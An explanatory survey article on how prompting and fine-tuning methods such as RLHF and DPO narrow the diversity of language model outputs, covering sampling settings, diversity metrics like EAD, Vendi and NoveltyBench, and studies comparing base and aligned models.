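# How Prompting and Fine-Tuning Affect the Diversity of Language Model Outputs

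## What alignment methods do and what output diversity is

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and a chatbot builds its answer by drawing at random from those probabilities many times. Two people who ask the same question can get different answers, and output diversity is how much these answers vary. Alignment methods are techniques developers use to make a model follow instructions and show the values they want, such as honesty. They all work by shifting the probabilities, so they also affect how much the answers vary, often reducing the variation.

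### How a model produces an answer

Models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws a marker that ends the answer. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. An answer is thus a sample from a distribution over complete answers, which is far too large to write out.

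Developers can adjust the draw without touching the model. One common setting is the temperature, t, which divides every score before the conversion to probabilities:

p(i) = exp(u(i)/t) / Σ exp(u(j)/t)

Here u(i) is the score of token i, and the sum runs over all tokens j. At t = 1 the software uses the model's own probabilities. A lower temperature favours the tokens that were already likely, and a higher one flattens the distribution. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 78%, 20% and 2%, while a temperature of 2 changes them to about 47%, 33% and 19%.

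The other common setting is top-p, or nucleus sampling. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* after experiments with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Searching for the most probable continuation produced repetitive loops, while drawing from the full distribution produced incoherent text, because tens of thousands of individually improbable tokens add up to a real chance of picking a bad one. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest, rescales the remaining probabilities and draws from them. In the example above, p = 0.9 keeps the first two tokens and drops the third. The method keeps more tokens when many words are plausible than when the next word is nearly certain.

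Holtzman and colleagues note from earlier work that lowering the temperature tends to improve the quality of text but reduce its diversity. On some leading models, however, developers can no longer adjust these settings. Anthropic tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k when they use Claude Fable 5.2. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, lists the removal of all three among the changes in the earlier Claude Opus 4.7. Developers who want varied answers from such a model have to get them from the prompt or from the model itself.

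### From base model to aligned model

Developers first train a base model, which learns only to predict text, mostly from the web. Given a question, a base model may continue with an answer or with more questions, because web pages also contain lists of questions. An aligned model, or instruct model, is one that developers have trained further to follow instructions and behave in approved ways. All training after the base model is called post-training, and it usually consists of supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning.

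Induction methods put a particular value into a model, whether base or aligned. They differ mainly in whether they change the context (the text the model reads before it answers) or the weights (the billions of numbers inside the model that determine its scores).

A system prompt changes only the context. It is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's message, such as an instruction to be candid about what the assistant does not know. It needs no training data, and the developer can rewrite or delete it in a minute, but it requires a model that has learned to follow instructions.

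Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes a model's weights by training it on prompts paired with example answers. Training raises the probability of each example answer, token by token. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained a summarisation model on about 120,000 Reddit posts and their summaries. Example answers can also come from another language model, as they did for the models the paper evaluated on general instruction following.

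Good examples are expensive to write, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such judgements to train the model. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first sample answers from the model and collect human judgements of them, often as a choice between two. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements as a score. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Kirk and colleagues trained their reward model for summaries on about 64,000 comparisons. They started reinforcement learning from the SFT model and included a penalty for drifting away from it (the KL penalty).

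Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparison but needs no separate reward model. Each training item is a prompt with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a reference model, which is the model before DPO training. Because the pairs can come from existing collections, instilling a value with DPO takes fairly little work.

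Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human judgement with an automatic check. The model attempts a problem, and a program tests whether the code runs correctly or the final number is right. The developer needs problems with checkable results but no worked solutions, which suits mathematics and programming. It is harder to see how a program could check whether an answer is honest, let alone curious, so for most values developers realistically have to use one of the other methods.

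Developers can freeze a model's original weights and train only low-rank adapters (LoRA), a much smaller set of numbers that the software adds to those weights. They can also combine training with prompting, first training the model toward a value and then asking for the same value in the system prompt.

### One prompt, five good answers

Suppose the prompt "Suggest one hobby for someone who has just retired" has five acceptable answers. The probabilities below are invented, but the way they change is typical.

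| Answer | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 30% | 92% |
| A walking group | 25% | 5% |
| Painting | 20% | 2% |
| Chess | 15% | 0.7% |
| Singing in a choir | 10% | 0.3% |

Before alignment, two draws give the same hobby 22.5% of the time. After alignment, they do so about 85% of the time. In ten draws, the expected number of different hobbies falls from about 4.3 to 1.7. A retiree who asks once loses little, because gardening is a perfectly good suggestion, and a reviewer who read the aligned model's answers one by one would find nothing to correct. The loss affects people who ask again hoping for a fresh idea. It also affects users as a group, since out of a thousand retirees, about 920 now hear about gardening and three about choirs.

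Like that reviewer, the reward model in RLHF scores one answer to one prompt, and the score does not depend on what the language model would output on other occasions. ChatGPT's jokes are the best-known real example. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* mentions the "infamous observation" that the chatbot could produce only a handful of jokes, though any one of them may be fine the first time.

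Some of the narrowing is intended. A real base model would also give some probability to text that suggests no hobby at all, and nothing of value is lost when training removes it. The concern is how the remaining probability is spread over the answers that were already good before training.

The effect of the sampling settings depends on this spread. Suppose the software applied them to whole answers. With top-p at 0.9, the first model could still produce four hobbies, because the top four add up to exactly 90%, but the second could produce only gardening. Raising the temperature to 2 would reduce gardening's share in the second model from 92% to about 66%, still more than twice its share in the first. In practice, the software applies temperature to each token separately, so a setting high enough to make a dominant answer less likely can also produce nonsense at any later word.

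The table shows per-input diversity, which is the variation among answers to the same prompt. From here on, "diversity" means per-input diversity unless otherwise specified. Across-input diversity is the variation among answers to different prompts. Suppose a model always suggests gardening to retirees, skateboarding to teenagers and baking to night-shift nurses. It has across-input diversity but no per-input diversity. Its across-input diversity would fall if it began to recommend gardening to everyone, or to put every suggestion into the same cheerful three-sentence template.

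Kirk and colleagues measured both kinds of diversity by drawing 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs at a temperature of 1. For per-input diversity, they scored how varied each group of 16 was and averaged the scores over the 500 inputs. For across-input diversity, they took the first output for each input and scored how varied those 500 texts were. The procedure works with any numerical measure of variety, whether it counts different word sequences or compares meanings.

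In November 2022, Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* described how text-davinci-002, an early aligned model from OpenAI, gave nearly identical replies to odd questions such as "are bugs real?", while its base model's replies varied widely. The following year, Kirk and colleagues found in their summarisation experiment that RLHF left much less per-input diversity than SFT on two of three measures, and slightly less across-input diversity.

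Raising the temperature also did little to restore diversity in the 2022 observations. At 1.4, Conjecture saw little change in the replies about bugs. At 1.9, the replies still followed the old template until they broke down into word salad. This was one model and a handful of prompts, so it does not rule out that temperature helps elsewhere. The post first attributed the behaviour to RLHF, but was later corrected because, according to several credible sources, OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 in some other way. Evidently, methods other than RLHF can also narrow a model's outputs.

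### Adding a value without losing variety

Developers need to get a model to show a value without losing the variety that users need. For example, an honest assistant should not invent facts about choirs, but honesty gives it no reason to stop recommending them. Similarly, a curious model often asks the user follow-up questions. If training for curiosity made it end every reply with the same question, it would nominally show curiosity but would only be repeating a habit.

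Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) tested almost exactly this choice in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*. They induced each of 15 traits in eight openly available models, using a system prompt, DPO training with LoRA, or both. The traits include honesty, curiosity, empathy and humour, as well as deception and violence, which they included to study safety and advise against instilling.

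For the training data, they pooled four public collections of preference pairs and had a language model list the values each answer expressed. To build the honesty set, they kept the pairs in which exactly one answer showed honesty. They swapped the labels wherever the original raters had rejected the honest answer, so that training always rewarded it.

This procedure yielded 31,483 pairs for honesty and 15,758 for curiosity, but only 637 for violence. The quality of the data also varied. Three annotators checked a sample of the answers meant to show each value. At least one of them saw honesty in 84% of the honesty sample, but only 54% of the curiosity sample was recognized as curiosity by at least one annotator, and they often mistook it for engagement. A system prompt avoids these problems because it requires only a sentence or two naming the value.

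Arora and colleagues measured how often the models expressed the value they had induced, along with refusals of harmful requests, human-like language and scores on standard tests. They did not set out to measure how varied the answers remained, but other experiments have. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) cites several that found a loss of diversity during post-training, under both SFT and reinforcement learning. A system prompt can still affect diversity without changing the weights, because it precedes every answer and each instruction in it can shift the probability of every token that follows.

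## Deciding which variation to keep and measuring it

A developer who wants to preserve variety first has to decide which differences between answers are worth preserving. The retiree in the earlier example benefits from hearing about choirs as well as gardening, but not from the model inventing a different choir each time. The decision depends on the task and determines which measurements make sense.

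### What should vary in each task

In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) sort tasks into eight categories and specify for each what would make two answers meaningfully different to a user. They call such differences "functional diversity."

| Task | Example | What should vary |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | Nothing |
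| Several correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | The answer |
| Random choice | Roll an imaginary six-sided die | The outcome |
| Problem with a checkable solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | The method |
| Open-ended problem or design | Design a comfortable room that uses little energy | The approach |
| Encyclopedia question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | The factual perspective |
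| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle | Creative elements, such as tone or theme |
| Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | The view or perspective |

A model asked how many divisors 196 has should answer nine every time, but its explanation can vary. One answer might list the divisors, while another might factor 196 into 2² × 7² and multiply 3 by 3. A student who did not follow one method may well benefit from the other.

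A request for a story allows much more variation. Jain and colleagues want stories to differ in elements such as plot, genre and point of view, because a model can change its vocabulary and still repeat the same story arc. They also warn that a developer who pushes for variety on encyclopedia questions could produce a model that misrepresents historical events.

A contested political question, such as whether sixteen-year-olds should have the vote, is harder to place, because some parts of the answer should vary and others should not. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, offers a way to separate them by asking what each part of an answer is for. The framework has four contexts:

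- **Factual:** the aim is correctness, so variation counts as error.
- **User-facing:** the aim is usefulness, and variation usually counts as creativity or choice.
- **Societal:** the aim is fair representation, and sameness is the failure, because a model that always falls back on the majority's outlook leaves other people out.
- **Safety:** the aim is robustness, so the model should keep to its limits however someone phrases the request.

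Several contexts can apply to one prompt. Dhingra's example is a person who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. Every answer should give the same medical facts and avoid dangerous doses, but the treatments suggested should vary widely. In the voting-age case, turnout figures should stay constant while the arguments cover the positions people hold. An induced value such as honesty should also stay constant, whichever side of the debate an answer presents.

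The right amount of variation also depends on whether the developer compares answers given to different users or to the same user. Dhingra notes that conversations should vary between users, but responses to any one user should stay consistent with the preferences that user has expressed.

### Spread is not the same as representation

A model can present several viewpoints by combining them in one answer or by giving different answers on different occasions. According to Dhingra, current models tend to combine them. Measuring per-input diversity can therefore give a misleading picture of how many viewpoints readers see. If a model gives everyone the same even-handed survey of the voting-age debate, it has almost no per-input diversity, even though every reader sees every position. It would have more measurable variety if it argued for changing the voting age in sixteen different styles, but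 its readers would never see an opposing argument.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) call statistical spread "distributional diversity" and the presence of different perspectives "representational diversity". They acknowledge that their metrics measure only spread. The metrics can show that a model's answers have narrowed, but not which perspectives have disappeared.

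Measuring representation requires units of content. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Augenstein et al., 2025) used individual claims about the world, extracting 70 million of them from 1.7 million responses by 27 models on 155 topics covering 12 countries. The diversity of claims had increased substantially over three years, but every model still produced less diverse claims than a search baseline. Claims are a sensible unit for questions about information. For the voting-age question, the unit would be a position or an argument, and someone would have to list these before checking which ones appear in the responses.

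### Drawing the samples

Most experiments on per-input diversity use roughly the same sampling and averaging procedure as Kirk and colleagues. They draw K answers to each prompt at a fixed temperature and use the same prompts for every model. Before measuring diversity, researchers should remove any reasoning trace, which is the working that some models write before their final answer, and score the quality of each answer.

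Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, with about 500 prompts for most tasks. They studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose creators released a copy from every stage of training. Olmo 3's creators recommend a temperature of 1 for the base model, but Karouzos and colleagues used the same settings for every model so that any differences in the answers would come from the models. The base model's answers therefore vary less than they would in normal use. Developers whose provider does not let them set the temperature can only use the default and record which version of the model they tested.

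Researchers have to remove reasoning traces before scoring diversity, because two traces can differ for pages and end in the same answer. A user who reads only the answer gains nothing from that variety. The resulting score covers only final answers, so a researcher interested in different solution strategies would need to score the reasoning separately.

### Metrics based on wording

The simplest metrics count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. If a group of answers contains T n-grams in total, of which U are different, then:

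distinct-n = U / T

A score of 1 means that no n-gram occurs twice. The ratio falls as texts get longer, even if the words are chosen in the same way, which is a weakness. If a program picks words uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 1,000, a text of 100 words will contain about 95 different ones and score 0.95, while a text of 1,000 words will contain about 632 and score 0.63.

Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) divide U by the number of different items that T uniform draws from a vocabulary of size V would produce on average:

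EAD-n = U / (V × (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T))

Both random texts now score about 1. Karouzos and colleagues took V from the model's tokenizer and averaged the result over n from 1 to 5. With a tokenizer's vocabulary, the adjustment can be slight. For sixteen answers of 200 tokens each and a vocabulary of 100,000, the expected number of distinct tokens is about 3,150 out of 3,200, so EAD and the plain ratio nearly coincide. Real text also repeats common words far more often than uniform draws would. For both reasons, the length of the answers is worth reporting beside the score.

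### Metrics based on meaning

To compare meanings, researchers use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. Mean pairwise embedding distance is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs of answers:

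D = 1 − average of cos(e(i), e(j)) over all pairs i < j

Here e(i) is the embedding of answer i. A value near 0 means the answers are nearly the same, and a value near 1 means they are very different.

Embeddings can be a poor guide to disagreement. "Sixteen-year-olds should vote" and "sixteen-year-olds should not vote" share a topic and almost all their words. An inference classifier is a model that estimates whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair of answers, Karouzos and colleagues took the probability of entailment minus the probability of contradiction, and averaged the result over both orders to get a score s(i, j). Logical diversity is then:

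D(NLI) = 1 − average of s(i, j) over all pairs i < j

The natural language inference (NLI) score is near 0 if the answers entail each other, near 1 if they are neutral, and above 1 if contradictions outweigh entailments. NLI classifiers are trained on single sentences, so Karouzos and colleagues had to line up longer answers sentence by sentence. They also could not tell whether a high score reflected a real range of stances or incoherence, as when one Olmo 3 model scored above 1 on value-laden questions.

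Another approach sorts answers into classes and counts the classes. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NOVELTYBENCH*, treat two answers as functionally equivalent if a user who has seen one would be unlikely to benefit from seeing the other. For example, two stories with the same plot but different character names fall into one class. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. It agreed with the human label on 79% of the remaining 100. Software then takes a model's answers in order, compares each one with a random member of every existing class, and starts a new class if it finds no match. The metric distinct_k is the number of classes among k answers. It is unrelated to the similarly named metric that counts distinct n-grams.

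NoveltyBench combines this count with quality in a second metric, which represents a user who keeps asking for another answer with probability p:

utility_k = (1 − p)/(1 − p^k) × Σ p^(i−1) × new(i) × u(i)

The sum runs over the k answers in order. The term new(i) is 1 if answer i starts a new class and 0 if it repeats an old one, and u(i) is its quality from 1 to 10, which the researchers derived from a reward model. They set p at 0.8. If a model gives ten answers of quality 8 that all fall into one class, its utility is about 1.8. If the second answer starts a new class and the other eight repeat those two classes, utility rises to 3.2. Ten answers of quality 8 in ten different classes have a utility of 8.

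The researchers wrote 100 of the benchmark's prompts and selected the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. All of them should have many good answers. Zhang and colleagues tested 20 aligned models from 2025 or earlier, drawing ten answers per prompt at a temperature of 1, and separately tried several ways of prompting for more variety. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 2.88 classes and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.76. Meta's very small Llama 3.2 1B had the most, at 6.74, but its utility was 2.81, below GPT-4o's 3.27. Someone choosing by the number of classes alone would have picked Llama, even though its additional answers were often not much use.

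The Vendi score also expresses diversity as an effective number of different answers, but it works from similarities and needs no classes. Karouzos and colleagues arranged the cosine similarities of the K answers in a K × K matrix and divided every entry by K. The eigenvalues of the resulting matrix, λ(1) to λ(K), add up to 1 and show how the variation is distributed among independent directions. The score is:

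Vendi = exp(−Σ λ(i) log λ(i))

The score ranges from 1, when all the answers are identical, to K, when no two are at all similar. Suppose a model gives four answers that form two identical pairs, with no similarity between the pairs. The rows of the similarity matrix are 1 1 0 0, 1 1 0 0, 0 0 1 1 and 0 0 1 1. Dividing the matrix by 4 gives eigenvalues of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. Each eigenvalue of 0.5 contributes 0.5 × log 2 to the sum and the zeros contribute nothing, so the score is exp(log 2) = 2, which matches the number of different answers.

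Three identical answers and one unrelated answer have a mean pairwise distance of 0.5 and a Vendi score of about 1.75. Four answers in which every pair has a similarity of 0.5 have the same mean distance but a Vendi score of about 2.9. A retiree might still prefer the first group, which contains two distinct hobbies, to four variations on one theme. The Vendi score therefore does not count distinct ideas, and mean distance cannot distinguish the two groups at all. Agreement between the two metrics is also weak confirmation of either, because, as Karouzos and colleagues point out, both use the same similarities.

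### Counting only the good answers

All the metrics above except utility give credit for bad answers. If a base model drifts into a list of web links, that answer differs greatly from its others and raises its diversity score. Quality-filtered diversity avoids this by discarding the bad answers before scoring the rest. Karouzos and colleagues measured a mean distance of 0.41 among all the programs that the Olmo 3 base model wrote for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 0.12 among the correct ones. The filtered figure covers only problems with at least two correct programs, so it probably overrepresents easier problems.

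Filtering outputs for quality can change which model looks more diverse. Preference-trained models usually look less diverse than base models when every output counts. But Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, found that preference-trained models are more diverse among high-quality outputs, according to Karouzos and colleagues' summary. In an invented example, a base model gives sixteen answers, of which four are usable, each with a different idea. A preference-trained model gives sixteen usable answers that contain six ideas between them. The base model's answers are more varied overall, but the preference-trained model gives the user more usable ideas.

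In the same example, which model scores higher on diversity depends on how the developer filters. If the developer takes the average distance among usable answers, the base model still scores higher, because its four usable answers have nothing in common. If the developer counts the different usable answers in a fixed number of draws, the aligned model scores higher. Counting is closer to what a user experiences when bad answers take time to read. The average is more informative about whether training has removed good alternatives or mistakes. In Olmo 3, the balance between the two varied greatly from task to task.

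The filter needs a definition of quality. Mathematics and code can be checked automatically, but for stories and advice, researchers rely on a reward model or another language model as a judge. If the judge scores conventional answers higher, the filter will remove the unusual ones that the developer hoped to keep. The filter can also select for a value the developer wants to instil. For instance, to find out whether training for honesty has reduced variety, researchers can compare the diversity of honest answers before and after the training.

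### How scores mislead

Wording can become more varied while meaning becomes less varied. On a set of creative writing prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that EAD, a measure of n-gram diversity, rose from 0.23 for the Olmo 3 base model to 0.80 for a fully trained one, while mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer who tracked only n-grams would have concluded that training made the stories much more diverse.

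Embeddings have the opposite weakness. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Hu, Underwood and colleagues (2026) found that different models produce outputs that are similar in meaning but different in form, and that embedding similarity hides this split. Whether the difference in form matters again depends on the task. Someone choosing between two poems may care mostly about form, whereas someone asking for medical advice gains little from hearing the same advice in another style. It seems best to report form and meaning separately.

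Answers that contain several suggestions can also distort the count. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They had a language model label what each answer compared time to, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. They calculated the effective number of comparisons from the shares of the labels, much as the Vendi score is calculated from eigenvalues, and got 6.23. But 132 of the 750 answers offered several metaphors. When Schaeffer and colleagues kept only the answers that gave one, the effective number fell to 1.86. Either figure may be right, depending on whether users want a choice within an answer or a fresh answer each time.

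Answer length should be checked alongside every diversity metric. Schaeffer and colleagues also tried five rewordings of their prompt, and the median answer length ranged from 0.74 to 3.01 times the original. The rewording that raised diversity most also produced the shortest answers, so length could not explain the gain.

The hardest problem may be interpreting an embedding score on its own. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) reported in *Artificial Hivemind* that the average similarity between one model's answers to the same prompt typically exceeds 0.8, compared with only 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to different prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues objected that any two sensible answers to the same prompt will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. From the answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected, they picked pairs that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as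 a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

The objection weakens the original finding but doesn't overturn it, because same-prompt pairs in Jiang and colleagues' data still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that only a comparison with human answers could show how much of the similarity is specific to models. They tried to collect human answers but stopped because they suspected that language models had written most of their crowdworkers' submissions.

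*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) makes such a comparison in 13 languages. Answers to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.657 when they came from two people and 0.857 when they came from the same model. The gap was the same size with a second embedding model, and it also appeared in every language under a metric that compares only runs of characters. The study compares a population with a single model, and one person who answered the same prompt fifty times might also be repetitive. But a population is the relevant comparison for a model used by millions of people.

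### Choosing and checking a metric

Every embedding score depends on how the embedding model measures similarity. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) recommends a paired-edit probe as a quick check of whether an embedding model separates the distinctions that matter for a task. For the voting-age question, a developer could make two edited versions of one answer, one that reverses the position in as few words as possible and one that keeps the position but changes the phrasing. If the new phrasing changes the embedding more than the reversal does, the score will mostly reflect style.

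Comparing metrics with human judgement tests them more directly. Jain and colleagues had 11 people judge whether the two answers in each of 105 pairs were meaningfully different, then compared the majority verdicts with several metrics. The pairs covered every task category except mathematical problem-solving.

| Metric | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Language-model judges that knew what should vary in the task | 0.90 to 0.94 |
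| Embedding distance | 0.78 |
| Vocabulary | 0.63 |
| NoveltyBench's classifier | 0.60 |
| File compression | 0.28 |

The averages combine very different results across tasks. On prompts with several correct answers, such as naming a Spanish-speaking country, embedding distance scored 0.82 and NoveltyBench's classifier only 0.13. On prompts with one correct answer, embedding distance scored only 0.43. The judges' advantage is plausible because they had instructions about what to look for, but each category had only 15 pairs, and GPT-4o wrote all the answers.

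Schaeffer and colleagues are sceptical of language-model judges, citing evidence that they prefer text resembling their own output and that their ratings change with the prompt's wording and the choice of judge. Jain and colleagues' results show no obvious favouritism, as GPT-4o agreed with people slightly less often than the other two judges did. Still, Schaeffer and colleagues are probably right that nobody has validated a metric of meaning on real users' open-ended requests at the scale of current studies. A developer with a narrower task can detect a metric that fails badly on it by labelling about a hundred pairs of answers from that task.

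## How base and aligned models differ in diversity

To measure how alignment affects diversity, researchers need both a base model and its aligned version. Many commercial developers release only the aligned version, so most of the evidence comes from open models in the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. In nearly every comparison, the aligned version's answers vary less, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the model, the task and the metric.

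The early experiment by Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with SFT and did not measure the diversity of a base model, so it shows the effect of adding one stage of alignment to another. They found lower diversity after RLHF only in summaries. In initial tests on general instruction following, they saw no meaningful differences, possibly because their metrics suit short outputs and those answers were long. GPT-4, acting as the judge, rated the RLHF model's less diverse summaries above the SFT model's.

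Jiang and colleagues' *Artificial Hivemind* extended the question from one model to many and found that different developers' models also gave similar answers to the same open-ended query, like the river metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues counted. A user who asks another chatbot for a second opinion may therefore get a similar answer. But comparing chatbots doesn't show how varied the same models' answers were before alignment.

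### Random numbers, games and poems

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) directly compared base and aligned models on tasks that reward unpredictability. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 base model, at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), against four aligned versions. One was Meta's own Llama-Instruct. The other three came from Tulu 3, an openly documented training recipe: one after SFT, one after DPO, and one after the full recipe, which adds reinforcement learning.

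In the simplest task, West and Potts asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers. A fair generator gives every number about 9% of the time. The aligned models favored 7, as people do. They gave it far more often than any other number, and Llama-Instruct gave it most of the time. The base models came much closer to an even spread, and their divergence from it was roughly a tenth as large as the aligned models'. But 7 was still their most common answer, so alignment seems to have exaggerated an existing bias.

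The result changed when one answer had to contain ten random numbers. At 70 billion parameters, all three Tulu versions spread their numbers more evenly than the base model did, because they avoided repeats. Ten fair draws from eleven numbers usually include about three repeats, and so did the base model's sequences, but each aligned model's sequences most often had none.

Games are a more realistic test than generating random numbers, which other software can do easily, because an agent that bargains for a user may need to be hard to predict. West and Potts had each model play 500 ten-round games of rock paper scissors against a program that read the model's probabilities and always countered its most likely move. In a second game, the model picked a hiding place and the program searched the most likely one. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost for the larger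 models.

| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu after SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu after DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Full Tulu recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Every aligned version did worse than the base model, although all five started from the same weights. Results varied widely among the aligned versions. The aligned models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. In some rounds, Llama-Instruct put almost all its probability on one move.

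For the last task, poetry, West and Potts asked for four-line poems on four everyday topics and ran contests among fifteen poems, five each from the base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tulu model. Crowdworkers compared poems in pairs for originality, pleasantness or overall preference. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics but never the most pleasant. It won one of the four contests on preference, but its poems had the lowest median rank. Preference correlated with pleasantness (rank correlation 0.34) but not with originality (−0.08). The experiment was small, with four topics and 720 comparisons, but it suggests one reason why training on people's preferences might reduce originality. The crowdworkers recognised original poems but did not particularly prefer them.

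Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, found that alignment also reduces conceptual diversity, which they studied partly through the colours that models associate with words. People differ in these associations, so a researcher who simulates a group of human participants by sampling repeatedly from an aligned model may get responses that agree more than real people's would.

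### When ten answers agree

Sameness causes a less obvious problem for anyone who samples a model repeatedly to check its reliability. If a model gives a different date each time someone asks when a treaty was signed, it is probably guessing. One formal version of this check, semantic entropy, sorts the answers into clusters by meaning and calculates:

SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of answers in cluster c. Ten answers in ten different clusters give the maximum, and ten answers in one cluster give zero. The check works only if a model's wrong answers vary more than its right ones.

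Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, tested whether alignment removes the variation that the check needs. The base and instruct versions of Qwen3-14B, an open model, each answered 200 questions ten times. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Software put two answers in the same cluster if they shared enough pairs of adjacent characters. The base model averaged 9.26 clusters per question out of a possible ten, and the instruct model averaged 3.58. All ten answers fell into one cluster for 1% of questions with the base model and 28.5% with the instruct model.

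When all the sampled answers to a question fall into one cluster, semantic entropy is zero whether the answer is right or wrong. Liu scored each method by the probability that it gives a wrong answer higher uncertainty than a right one, so 0.5 is chance level. Semantic entropy scored exactly 0.5 on these questions. The model's average uncertainty about each next token, which can be computed from a single answer, scored 0.603. This is better than chance but too low to identify wrong answers reliably.

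Variation in answers to factual questions therefore has some value, even though it counts as error. If a model trained toward honesty starts answering these questions more consistently, its developer should check whether it has become more accurate or just repeats the same mistakes. Liu's rule of thumb is to sample ten answers per question and not to treat agreement as a sign of reliability if all ten fall into a single cluster on more than 5% of questions.

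The Qwen result is an extreme one. Liu also compared two other base models with aligned versions built on them, using the same questions and method:

| Base model | Aligned version | Clusters before | Clusters after | One cluster after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-14B Instruct | 9.26 | 3.58 | 28.5% |
| Mistral 7B | Zephyr | 9.28 | 8.01 | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tulu 3 | 9.46 | 9.31 | 0.5% |

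For Tulu 3, the overall difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Liu concludes that the loss of diversity depends on the training recipe, which seems right but may not be the whole explanation. The software compared wording, and the main test limited answers to 40 tokens. On 50 of the questions, raising the limit to 200 tokens increased the number of clusters for the instruct version of Qwen from 3.02 to 8.30. Part of that increase comes from how the software compares texts, because long texts share a smaller proportion of character pairs even when they make the same point.

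Tulu 3 also shows how much the metric matters, since a model can keep varying its phrasing while its choices narrow. By Liu's clusters, the 8-billion-parameter version lost almost no diversity compared with its Llama base. But West and Potts tested the same recipe on the same base and found an exaggerated preference for 7 and much worse play in both games.

### The branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the narrowing in the probabilities themselves, which avoids having to decide when two answers are the same. Their branching factor is the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step:

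B = exp(H / N)

H is the entropy of the model's distribution over complete answers, and N is the length in tokens. If the model always chose among four equally likely tokens, B would be 4. It would be lower if the probabilities were unequal. If each of the five hobbies in the earlier example were a single token, the branching factor at that step would fall from about 4.7 before alignment, with gardening at 30%, to about 1.4 after alignment, with gardening at 92%.

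Small differences in the branching factor per token compound over an answer. Over ten tokens, a factor of 3 gives about 59,000 effective continuations, while a factor of 1.2 gives about six.

Yang and colleagues could not calculate entropy over every possible answer, so they estimated it from 50 sampled answers per prompt. For short samples, they calculated the entropy at each step. For long ones, they used an estimate based on the probability the model gave to its own sample, which approaches the same value as the text gets longer. They compared base and aligned models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families on multiple-choice questions, news writing, stories, tasks with banned words, and prompts made of random characters. They used a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9.

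The aligned models' branching factors were typically 2 to 5 times lower than the base models'. The gap was widest at the beginning of an answer, where alignment could reduce the branching factor tenfold, for instance from 12 to 1.2. Alignment affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did.

In both base and aligned models, the branching factor usually falls as an answer gets longer, because each token constrains the ones after it. When Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of an answer with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then declined again. Alignment lowers the starting branching factor and makes the early decline steeper.

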